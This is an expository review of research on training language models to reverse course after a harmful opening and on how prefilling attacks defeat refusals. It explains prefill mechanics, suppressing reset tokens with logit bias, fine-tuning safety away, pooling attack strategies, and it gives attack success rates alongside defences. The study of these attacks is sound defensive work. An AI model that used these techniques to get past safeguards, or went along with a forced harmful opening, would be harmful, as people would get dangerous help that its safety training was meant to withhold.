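# Robustness of trained course reversal to prefilling and adaptive attacks

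## What the model is trained to do and what the attacker controls

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer them as chat assistants train them to refuse harmful requests, and the refusal usually comes in the opening words of the response. Course reversal is a turn to a safe continuation after harmful text has already appeared in the response or in the reasoning that precedes it. Researchers at Meta, Google and Princeton, among others, have trained models to do this, partly because an attacker who can write the first words of the response can easily skip the refusal. This tactic is known as prefilling. Whether the trained reversal withstands an attack depends a good deal on what the attacker can control.

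### One token at a time

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the user's request x and the response so far, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, the model computes a probability P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, appends it to the response and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces an end token or fills its context window, the maximum length of text it can handle (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

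The formula has no term for who wrote the earlier tokens, and a prefill exploits this. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) uses ŷ₁ … ŷₖ for the first k tokens of the response, which the attacker fixes. The model draws token k + 1 from P(· | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ), and generation then runs as usual.

The model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens. A chat template, a small piece of formatting code, puts special tokens around each message to show whether it comes from the user, the assistant or the operator's standing instructions. These tokens vary by developer, and *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists three incompatible sets for Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2's template has no slot for standing instructions.

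To get a reply, the software typically ends the model's input with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. To prefill a reply, it adds text after that marker and omits the marker that would end the turn. Developers have innocent reasons to do this. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used open-source library, gives the example of supplying the first characters of a JSON record so that the model completes it in the right format. The guide also covers reasoning models, which write out their working before a final answer. Prefilling the reasoning leaves the reasoning block open, whereas prefilling the final answer closes it before generation starts, so the model cannot continue inside it.

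Three training methods recur in work on course reversal. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a request and a good response, and adjusts the weights (the model's internal numbers) to make each token of the response more probable. It does not train the model to produce the request, a practice Lambert calls prompt masking. The same masking lets a trainer include a harmful opening in an example without teaching the model to write one. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses pairs of responses to the same request, one marked as better, and makes that one more probable relative to the other than it is under a frozen copy of the starting model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The mistakes used in the first two methods usually come from a dataset prepared in advance, whereas reinforcement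 learning uses mistakes the model makes during training.

### Three forms of reversal

Suppose a bookshop runs an assistant that must never give away an ending. A customer asks about a detective novel, and the response so far reads: "The story takes place in a lighthouse in 1921. The keeper's sister is the murderer." The model can reverse course in three ways.

The model can discard its whole response. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to emit a reset token and then start a new response. The serving software deletes the first response, so the bookshop's customer would get only the new one, perhaps a line about the lighthouse and a suggestion to read the book. The spoiler stays in the model's context while it writes the replacement, which the researchers think can help it write a safer one. On a test set of harmful requests, resets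 made users wait about a second longer for the first useful token and reduced the number of useful tokens delivered per second by about 12%.

Restarting is wasteful when the fault is small. *Backtracking for Safety* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes pages of good code and then one offensive comment, and proposes removing only the bad span. In the bookshop example, the customer would keep the sentence about the lighthouse and lose the one about the sister. In this first version, the model had to write out the bad passage again before replacing it. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) shortened the procedure to two tokens, one for the kind of violation and one for the number of tokens to delete. The deletion again happens outside the model, in an output handler that keeps a small buffer so that it can cut text from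 a live stream, and the model's internal state is never rolled back.

The last option is to correct the mistake in plain words. The bookshop's model might go on: "I should not have told you that. I can say more about the setting instead." This needs no special token or cooperating software, but the customer has already read the spoiler. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trained models on responses that begin harmfully and change to a refusal. *Course-Correction* (2024) used 750,000 synthetic preference pairs that favour correcting course early. *SafeRI* (2026) applies the approach to models that take images as well as text. In its training examples, a short transition sentence leads from the last safe token into a safe continuation.

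### Levels of access

The table describes attackers by what they can change. Each row adds to the powers in the rows above it.

| Access | What the attacker can do | On a hosted API | On a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Word the request | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt plus prefill | Write the start of the response or of the reasoning | Only where the provider allows it | Yes |
| Decoding | Ban or favour tokens, set the randomness, draw new responses | In part: anyone can ask again, but the other settings depend on the provider | Yes |
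| Weights | Retrain or edit the model | No, apart from limited fine-tuning services | Yes |

An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from their control over it. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who has studied the weights but can act only through the provider's API. This is realistic because some companies publish a model and presumably run a version of it in their own products. The attacker can design a prompt on their own copy, with full access to the model's internals, and then send it to the hosted version.

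Control of decoding matters because the model resets by producing a token, and whoever controls decoding can change that token's probability. Zhang and colleagues lowered it sharply with a logit bias, a number that the software adds to a token's score before choosing the next token, and their model became twice as unsafe as without the bias. A milder bias left safety roughly unchanged. The test was meant to measure the trade-off between safety and speed, and it used ordinary harmful requests with no attack added, so its results can't be used to estimate what a hostile user could achieve with the same setting.

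Control of the weights gives an attacker even more power. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, and the share of harmful test requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six gradient updates. Attackers in 2026 may not even need to fine-tune a model themselves. To generate prefills without refusals, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI used a public copy of Gemma 3 27B that somebody had already modified to stop it refusing.

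How much protection a control token gives depends on whether the model is hosted or downloaded. Zhang and colleagues assume that the reset token is privileged, meaning the attacker cannot type it into a prompt or alter its probability. Sel and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption, even though their attacker knows the weights and can write the start of the response. The provider of a hosted model can make this assumption true by stripping the token from incoming text and refusing any request to change its probability. The provider can also delete the bad passage before the response leaves its servers or, as Zhang and colleagues point out, ignore whatever the model writes after a reset and send a stock refusal. Hosted models can also have separate filters on requests and responses.

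On the attacker's own computer, all of these protections are optional. Nothing deletes the text before the reset token, so in the bookshop example the murderer's name stays on the screen, followed by an odd symbol. The attacker can also set the token's probability to zero. If the attacker uses a prefill, part of the text before the reset is the attacker's own, and the model has revealed only what it added before turning back. Even so, a low attack success rate measured with privileged tokens applies only to a hosted service and not to the same weights after a download. A correction in plain words holds up better after a download because it doesn't depend on the serving software, though an attacker who controls decoding can interfere with ordinary words too.

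### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack yields a response judged harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines it for n requests with up to K responses each as the number of requests with at least one response judged harmful, divided by n. The name is a little misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that the rate counts how many of the attacker's goals were met and does not measure how many individual attempts failed.

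The judge is usually a program. The crudest kind, keyword matching, calls a response harmful if it contains none of the phrases on a list of refusals. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Keyword matching counted the attack as successful in 96.0% of 150 cases, but the rate was 2.7% when a language model scored whether the response was a specific and convincing answer. Many of the responses that keyword matching counted as successes didn't answer the request. For one of the three models tested, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching works especially badly for course reversal, because a complete harmful answer followed by an apology contains a refusal phrase and so counts as safe.

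Better judges still need to be used carefully. Struppek and colleagues used two, and their main results count a response as harmful only if both rated it as strong practical help. They withheld the prefill from both judges so that the attacker's words could not count against the model. A judge can also make different errors on different models. If a is the true success rate, and a judge catches a fraction TPR of harmful responses and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of safe ones, the measured rate will on average be TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This problem could affect a comparison between a model trained to reverse course and an ordinary one, because the trained model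 writes responses that are part harmful and part refusal, which the ordinary one seldom does.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the judge. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, ninety attempts raise the chance to about 60%, even though the attack itself is no better. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without any attack, first once each and then 100 times each.

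| Judge | One response per request | 100 responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Language model scoring specificity and persuasiveness | 0% | 50% |

Their own reading of the responses put the last column at about 42%, by an informal standard.

Prefill studies also give the attacker more tries by pooling different attacks. Struppek and colleagues wrote five variants of each of 23 prefill strategies. They report the success rate for the best single strategy, counting a success if any of its five variants works, and the rate for an attacker who can use all 23 strategies. For five of the six large recent models they highlight, the best single strategy had a success rate between 74% and somewhat over 90%, and pooling raised the rate to close to 100% for nearly all of them. They also made 115 attempts per request with no prefill,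 and an updated DeepSeek-R1 still produced a harmful response to 83% of the requests. Without that baseline, a reader would credit the prefill with successes that repetition alone could have produced.

Repeating a request helps an attacker only if the responses differ. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same input gives essentially the same response every time. Random sampling picks each token according to its probability, and raising the temperature setting makes less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. Zhang and colleagues found that moving from greedy decoding to a single sample at temperature 1 raised the unsafe rate of an ordinary fine-tuned Llama-3-8B from 5.2% to 14.4%, and that of their reset-trained version from 1.5% to 2.8%. With ten samples per request, the ordinary model gave at least one unsafe response to 66% of requests, and the reset-trained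 model to 16%.

Later work explains part of this. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled Llama 2 chat models under 49 decoding settings and found that the success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the chance that at least one of 49 responses would succeed rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed and raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough for someone who can keep asking. Nguyen and colleagues accept deterministic decoding as a control but advise against using it as the only test when the deployed model would normally sample.

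## Why a forced opening defeats a refusal

In a prefill attack on a harmful request x, the attacker writes the first k tokens of the response. The effect on a refusal is easiest to see by splitting the probability of a complete harmful answer, y₁ … yₙ, into its opening and the rest:

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ … yₖ | x) × P(yₖ₊₁ … yₙ | x, y₁ … yₖ)

Safety training can make a harmful answer unlikely by lowering either the chance that the model starts one or the chance that it finishes one already begun. Suppose training cuts the first chance to 1 in 10,000 but leaves the second at 90%. An ordinary user would then get the harmful answer about once in 11,000 tries. An attacker who supplies the opening would get it nine times in ten, because the model no longer has to produce the opening itself.

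### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training mainly lowers the first factor. They called this shallow alignment, meaning safety training whose effect falls mostly on the first few tokens of a response. They compared chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base versions, which had learned to predict text but had received no safety training. For 330 harmful requests, they took harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo and fed them to both versions token by token. At each position they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions:

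D = Σᵥ P_chat(v) × log[P_chat(v) / P_base(v)]

Here v runs over every token in the vocabulary, and D is zero when the two versions make the same predictions. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the next token much as the version without chat training did. Chat training also changes tone and format, so D does not measure safety alone, and its low values later in the answer are more striking as a result.

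The researchers then ran the reverse test, writing the start of a refusal for the base models. Without it, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. With one of five short refusal openings, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%. For Gemma it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Models with no safety training can evidently continue a refusal someone else has started, so a safety-trained model can score well on ordinary tests just by producing the opening. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful requests with one of two stock openings.

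When Qi and colleagues prefilled the chat models with the first k tokens of harmful answers, attack success rose quickly with k, from near zero to over 50%. The same weakness also explains some attacks that alter only the request. Attackers who append an optimised string of characters to a request usually choose the string to make the model more likely to begin its response agreeably.

Newer models show much the same weakness. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B on three sets of harmful requests. Without a prefill, no model gave harmful answers to more than 10.1% of any set. Prefilling the same short, agreeable opening for every request raised the rates to 54.1–89.0%. A deep prefill of 500 tokens raised them to 83.0–94.0%. The deep prefills were written for each request, so the increase reflects their content as well as their length.

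### How training leaves later tokens alone

Qi and colleagues suggested that ordinary training data give a model few chances to learn to refuse partway through an answer. People who write example responses don't normally begin a harmful answer and then decline to finish it. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so the grader has nothing to penalise. Recovery examples, which start with harmful text and then turn to a refusal, are meant to fill this gap.

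Another explanation, which doesn't depend on missing examples, is that training on whole refusals mostly teaches the model how to start them. Fine-tuning adjusts a model in proportion to its errors. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, fine-tuning pushes up that token's score with a strength of 1 − p. The first word of a refusal might have a probability of 0.05 in the base model, so the push is 0.95. Ten words later, when the refusal is well established, the next word might already have a probability of 0.99, so the push is only 0.01.

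Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) formalized this intuition as a theorem in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. If the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions with respect to its weights is smaller than C√(2ε) at the start of training, where the constant C limits how strongly the weights can affect the token scores. For ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.14C. The same reasoning applies to supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

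The theorem's assumption is much stronger than what the researchers observed. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful answers, but only to about 0.5. At that level ε is 0.5 and the bound is C, which rules out very little. Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible, and present the measurements as a softer version of the assumption. That seems reasonable as a description of a tendency. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) had already traced shallow alignment to gradients that concentrate in early tokens.

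Neither explanation makes the pattern inevitable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the conversation, commits to a decision, and then replies. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision, and fades afterwards. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change. An attacker who could write the decision might therefore still have considerable influence, although the training also made the reply more resistant.

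### How exposed open-weight models are

Struppek and colleagues ran the broadest survey of this weakness, testing 50 open-weight models from six providers. Their main benchmark contains 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table shows results for seven of the larger models with the prefill placed in the final answer, scored by the strict two-judge measure. For models that normally reason first, the attack skipped the reasoning or left it empty. Each column without a prefill uses the same number of attempts as the attack column to its right.

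| Model | No prefill, best group of 5 attempts | Best single strategy, 5 variants | No prefill, any of 115 attempts | Any of 23 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 23.5% | 91.1% | 67.0% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% | 88.3% | 81.0% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.6% | 91.1% | 8.9% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-2507 235B Instruct | 0.6% | 87.7% | 0.6% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
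| DeepSeek-R1 671B (updated) | 7.8% | 66.5% | 14.0% | 93.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.5% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 100% |

The Qwen3-2507 row shows most clearly that a model can reliably refuse ordinary harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prefills. Without a prefill, the model gave a harmful answer to only one of the 179 requests, even with 115 attempts at each. The best single prefill strategy got harmful answers to 87.7% of them. For Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, repeated attempts without a prefill reached much of the success rate that prefills did. DeepSeek-R1's rate without a prefill was 14.0% in the table but 83% when the researchers allowed it to reason, so a model's baseline can depend heavily on whether its reasoning is switched on.

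Larger models were no safer against prefilling. Among the Llama 3 chat models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the attack success rate with all strategies pooled stayed between 96.6% and 98.3%. Without a prefill, the rate was 88.8% for the smallest model and 67.0% for the largest, so the largest refused more often when its opening wasn't forced. In the Qwen3-2507 Instruct family, the 4-billion-parameter model was the hardest to attack, with a success rate of 85.5% against 96.6% for the two larger models. That might reflect weaker answers more than stronger safety, since an attack counted as a success only if both judges found the help substantial.

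Success rates varied widely between prefilling strategies. Across six large models, a generic expression of agreement succeeded for an average of 19.6% of requests, and agreement that mentioned the specific request succeeded for 47.1%. More elaborate framings did better still, while prefills that garbled the text did poorly. Some of these averages include prefills placed in the reasoning, where the judges could count harmful text as a success even if the final answer was a refusal.

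A successful prefill can also reduce the model's ability. When GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning stage was left empty, most strategies lowered its score on a set of mathematics problems by 10 to 54 percentage points, from a baseline of 96.2%. That loss may matter little for requests that call mainly for facts, as most in the benchmark did. Struppek and colleagues also compared the prefilled answers with those from copies of the models whose refusal behaviour had been removed. A language model acting as judge rated the prefilled answer better in 86.9% of comparisons for GPT-OSS-120B, but rated the modified copy's answer better in 85.8% for Qwen3-Next Instruct. Nobody checked whether the harmful instructions were correct.

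### What the model retains during a prefill

A model that continues a harmful answer may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still represent the harm but not refuse. In the second case, course-reversal training has to connect existing information to a refusal, which is presumably easier than teaching the model to detect the harm again.

Yang and colleagues looked for this information in the model's internal state, the list of numbers that each layer computes for each token. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change in a middle layer would, on average, affect the words the model goes on to produce. With it they turned a list of refusal words and a list of harm-related words into directions in the internal state. A state that points further along the refusal direction favours words such as "sorry" and "cannot". They then standardised each score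 against harmless conversations:

z = (c − μ) / σ

Here c measures how closely the state lines up with the direction, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of c for harmless prompts and their responses. A score of 0 is the average for harmless text, and 1 is one standard deviation above that average.

They tracked the scores through 572 short-prefill attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, of which 383 succeeded. The averages below come from one middle layer.

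| Signal | Outcome of attack | First prefill token | Last prefill token | While the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Succeeded | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal | Failed | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harmfulness | Succeeded | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harmfulness | Failed | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

In the successful attacks, the refusal signal halved over the prefill and was close to the harmless level while the model wrote its answer. The harmfulness signal fell much less and stayed more than one standard deviation above the harmless level. Yang and colleagues call this refusal-state erosion.

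However, the harmfulness signal also weakens during the attack. In successful attacks, it averaged 3.80 just before the response began and 1.55 at the first prefill token. Part of that drop may come from a change of baseline, because the researchers standardised the two positions separately. The claim that refusal fades faster than harmfulness therefore applies only from the first prefill token onwards.

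These measurements are correlations, and they have at least two other possible explanations. The failed attacks already had a higher refusal score at the first prefill token, so they may have involved requests that the model was more inclined to refuse. The scores during writing are also partly circular, because a model that is writing a refusal will score high on a direction built from refusal words.

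J-Anchor, a defence that Yang and colleagues built on these findings, provides stronger evidence because it intervenes on the model. It pushes the internal state back along the refusal directions during the prefill and the model's own writing. On one benchmark, this cut the success rate of short prefills against Llama-3.1-8B from 65.2% to 1.0%, and of 500-token prefills from 90.4% to 0.3%. Pushes along random directions left the rates at 49.5% and 80.5%. For this model, restoring the refusal signal causes refusals, and the choice of direction matters. On Gemma 4, random pushes reduced both rates to 0.3%, almost as low as targeted pushes did, so that result is weak evidence about refusal in particular.

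J-Anchor sets the strength of its correction from scores taken before the prefill begins. Leaving harmfulness out of that calculation raised the success rate of deep prefills against Qwen3.5-4B from at most 1.0% to between 9.0% and 23.9%. The harmfulness information was clearly useful, but it was measured before the prefill and used by a program outside the model. The intervention therefore did not test whether the model itself can use the harmfulness signal that remains after a prefill.

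In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the link itself, though their attacks changed only the prompt. They averaged the model's internal state over the first 32 tokens of the response. When attackers had used a persona or reworded the request, the state during the harmful answer resembled the state during ordinary harmful text, even if the model had not represented the request as harmful. Requests disguised as computer code produced a weaker signal. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B so that its harmfulness and refusal signals would rise together, both at the end of the prompt and during the response. The average attack success rate fell by a factor of 4.67. The training also included explicit refusals, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from connecting the signals during the response.

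The two studies disagree on whether the refusal signal comes back during a successful attack. Chua and colleagues found that it did during persona and rewording attacks, but argued that it came too late to change the answer. Yang and colleagues found it near the harmless level during prefill attacks. The studies differed in both attacks and methods. Chua and colleagues derived their directions from contrasting responses, not from word lists. Both studies still found information about harm in the model's state while it was writing a harmful answer.

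### Whether models can tell that text is not theirs

A model might also turn back because it can tell that somebody else wrote the opening. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested this on ten open-weight models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. They prefilled responses to 1,085 harmful requests, let the models continue, and then asked each model whether it had meant its response or produced it by accident. For comparison, they asked the same question about responses without a prefill. Their measure is the recognition gap:

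Gap = P(model says it meant the response | no prefill) − P(model says it meant the response | prefill)

When the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models described an average of 25.3% of the prefilled responses as intended. Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, 74.1 percentage points, but still described 12.7% as intended. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps.

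A model can disown a response without recognising that someone else wrote part of it. In Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim's tests with harmful prefills, the gap across all requests was 22 points for Qwen3-8B and 42 for Qwen3-14B. With harmless prefills of the same length, the gap for the Qwen models almost vanished, so these models were apparently reacting to the harmful content. The two Gemma models kept a gap at least as large with harmless prefills. The wording of the question also made a difference. When asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, three of the Qwen models almost always said no, with or without a prefill.

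To find out what produced the answers, the researchers edited the weights of six models to remove a direction associated with refusal. The gap shrank to within 6 points of zero in all six. Because this is an intervention, it supports a causal role for the refusal mechanism, but the comparison with random directions again gave mixed results. In Gemma-3-27B, removing random directions left an average gap of 17.6 points, against 2.4 for the refusal direction. In Qwen3-14B, removing a random direction reduced the gap about as much as removing the refusal direction did.

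Larger proprietary models can do better. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used trivial preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, rather than harmful content, so that a model could not be reacting only to harm. They inserted text that argued against the model's usual choice and later asked whether someone else had written any of the earlier text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own text. With the most helpful prompting, it identified 95% of those placed in its reasoning.

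Noticing an insertion and resisting it were partly separate. When the inserted text was the start of the answer, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged it but still went along with the preference it expressed in 28% of cases. In another 12%, the model returned to its usual choice without flagging anything. Across all the models, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08. Changes in writing style mainly affected detection, while a conflict with the model's usual preference mainly affected resistance. Some detection relied on superficial clues, such as hidden formatting tags left by the test software. When Wang and colleagues simply asked models to continue an altered conversation, almost none mentioned the alteration.

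A model may therefore be able to reverse course without working out who wrote the opening. Training it to work that out can backfire. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim trained nine models to disown prefilled responses when asked about them afterwards, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning. The recognition gap widened in every model with at least 8 billion parameters, but most models also became more likely to continue a harmful prefill, by as much as 28.6 percentage points for Gemma-3-27B. The training had rewarded only the answer to the follow-up question. The researchers think the same weights probably produce both that answer and the original continuation, so adjusting one disrupts the other.

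## Training models to reverse after a harmful opening

Recovery examples train a model directly on how to continue after a harmful opening, whereas Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim rewarded only the model's later answers about its response.

### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues built each example from a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They cut the harmful answer after k tokens and put the refusal straight after the cut, even if that fell in the middle of a sentence. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it was a random whole number from 1 to 100. Training minimised this loss:

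L = 0.2 × E[−log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)] + 0.8 × E[−log P(y′ | x′)]

E is an average over training examples, x′ is a harmless request, and y′ is the original model's answer to it. The term weighted 0.2 makes the refusal more probable after the harmful opening. The opening appears only as context, to the right of the bar, so the model is not trained to write it. The term weighted 0.8 keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

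Qi and colleagues collected only 256 harmful requests. They took refusals from Llama-2-7B-Chat and harmful answers from a copy they had fine-tuned to comply. Each batch held 16 of these examples and 64 harmless ones, and on average one example in ten contained a harmful opening. Training made ten passes through the 256 requests, for a total of 160 weight updates.

They then prefilled the model with the first tokens of harmful answers to 330 other requests. The table shows the average attack success rate over three runs.

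| Tokens prefilled | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The test requests were new to the model, and the prefills came from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo rather than the model that wrote the training answers, so the model had not simply memorised the openings. However, all four prefill lengths fall within the range of 1 to 100 tokens used in training. The scoring was also lenient towards the model, because GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

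As intended, the training increased the divergence between the trained model and the base model at later positions in harmful answers, where it had been low. General usefulness fell slightly, with the win rate against an older OpenAI model in a standard comparison dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. Qi and colleagues describe their procedure as suboptimal because they could only add recovery examples to a finished chat model, without access to the data and methods Meta had used for the original safety training.

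Further experiments suggest that much of the benefit comes from the harmful openings, not just the additional refusals. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025), models trained without these openings tended to become more vulnerable as the prefill grew longer, while models trained with them refused much more reliably. Giving extra weight to the tokens that begin the reversal, such as "cannot", helped further. This fits the earlier account of why training has little effect on later tokens, since the word that breaks off a harmful answer is much harder to predict than the rest of the refusal.

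Showing a model examples of course reversal can work even without training. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) put sample exchanges in the prompt. They attacked Vicuna-7B with six-token prefills and had a language model judge the responses. The attack succeeded on 92.5% of requests with no samples in the prompt and on 93.7% with samples of plain refusals. The rate fell to 15.0% when the sample answers began by agreeing and then refused.

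The same kind of samples reduced the rate for Mistral-7B only from 95.4% to 63.1%, and they made most models refuse many harmless requests. Anyone running a downloaded model could also delete the samples.

### Teaching a model to reset

Zhang and colleagues trained models to emit a reset token and start again. They used the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B because the chat versions had already received heavy safety training on private data, which would have obscured the effect of the reset training.

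The researchers took their safety data from a public collection of response pairs in which people had marked the less harmful response. They used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, to keep only the pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. This removed about 90% of the collection, leaving 1,367 pairs, which they mixed with 12,260 pairs about general tasks. In preliminary trials, an equal mix of safety and general data had made the models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer.

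The researchers next decided where in each unsafe response the reset should happen. They picked a random cut point and ran the classifier on the text before it, repeating this until the classifier flagged the text as unsafe. If the cut comes too early, the model has nothing harmful to react to, and if it comes too late, the model learns to write more of the harmful answer than necessary before resetting.

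Supervised fine-tuning then minimised the average of this loss:

L = −log P(reset ⊕ y⁺ | x ⊕ prefix(y⁻)) − log P(y⁺ | x)

Here y⁺ is the safe response, y⁻ is the unsafe one, and ⊕ joins pieces of text. As in Qi and colleagues' loss, the unsafe prefix appears only as context, so the model is not trained to produce it. The last part of the formula is ordinary training on the safe response, with no reset.

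DPO followed, with pairs that favoured a reset after unsafe text and pairs that discouraged one after safe text.

| Text so far | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe opening, reset, safe response | The full unsafe response |
| Safe | The full safe response | Safe opening, reset, unsafe response |

DPO doesn't reward the unsafe opening either. For any text w, let Δ(w) = log[P(w) / P_ref(w)], where P_ref is the probability under the frozen starting model. The DPO loss falls as Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected) rises. When the text so far is unsafe, both responses begin with the same opening, so its contribution cancels and leaves

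Δ(reset ⊕ y⁺ | x, opening) − Δ(rest of y⁻ | x, opening)

The model can increase this difference by making the reset and safe response more probable or the rest of the harmful answer less probable. Fine-tuning alone does not directly penalize continuing the harmful answer.

In the pairs meant to discourage resetting, the rejected response contains both an unnecessary reset and an unsafe ending, so the model can learn to avoid the ending without learning to avoid the reset. Zhang and colleagues mention an alternative in which the rejected response resets and then ends safely, but they didn't try it.

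The flaw may help explain why the trained models reset so often. On ordinary harmful requests, Gemma reset in 60.6% of responses and Llama in 49.9%. Versions trained on the same data without resets gave unsafe responses to about 11% and 5% of those requests, so many of the resets probably replaced safe text. In one published example, the model declines, resets and declines again. The models almost never reset on tests unrelated to safety.

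### Results against prefills

The attack prefilled a short, agreeable opening. The baseline models had the same training data but no reset examples.

| Model | Training | Attack success, baseline | Attack success, reset training | Reset rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Fine-tuning only | 53.3% | 22.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Fine-tuning and DPO | 50.4% | 11.6% | 92.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Fine-tuning only | 85.6% | 25.2% | 66.7% |
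| Llama-3-8B | Fine-tuning and DPO | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |

After DPO, Llama reset almost every time, and the attack almost always failed. Gemma reset nearly as often but was more than four times as likely to give a harmful response.

Fine-tuning alone gave substantial protection against prefills but very little on ordinary harmful requests, where Gemma reset in only 2.4% of responses and Llama in 0.2%. Resetting in 0.2% of responses can lower the unsafe rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, however good the replacements are. The unsafe rate on ordinary requests fell only slightly, from 10.6% to 9.0% for Gemma and from 5.3% to 4.8% for Llama. Resets were also rare under optimised attacks on the prompt.

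The far higher reset rates under prefilling might be a selection effect. When a model starts a harmful answer without a prefill, the request is probably one its safety training handles badly. A prefill forces a harmful opening onto every request, including the many the model would otherwise have refused. The prefilled text also resembles the training examples, in which the model never wrote the opening itself.

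DPO's success here seems to conflict with *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, which found DPO less effective against prefills than supervised fine-tuning on safe responses. DPO can satisfy its objective by making the harmful answer less probable, without teaching the model what to write instead. Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by fine-tuning first, which taught their models to write a safe response after a reset. During DPO, the models mainly needed to learn to reset more often.

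### Harmful responses after a reset

A high reset rate doesn't guarantee safety, because the new response can also be harmful. Let A be the attack success rate and R the reset rate. Let h₀ be the harmful share of responses without a reset, and h₁ the harmful share of final responses written after one. Then

A = (1 − R) × h₀ + R × h₁

Zhang and colleagues report A and R but not h₀ or h₁, though their figures limit the possible values of both. For Gemma after DPO, 7.3% of responses contained no reset. Even if all of these were harmful, they would account for only 7.3 points of the 11.6% success rate, so at least 4.3 points came from responses in which the model reset and then wrote something harmful. The table gives the same calculation for all four models.

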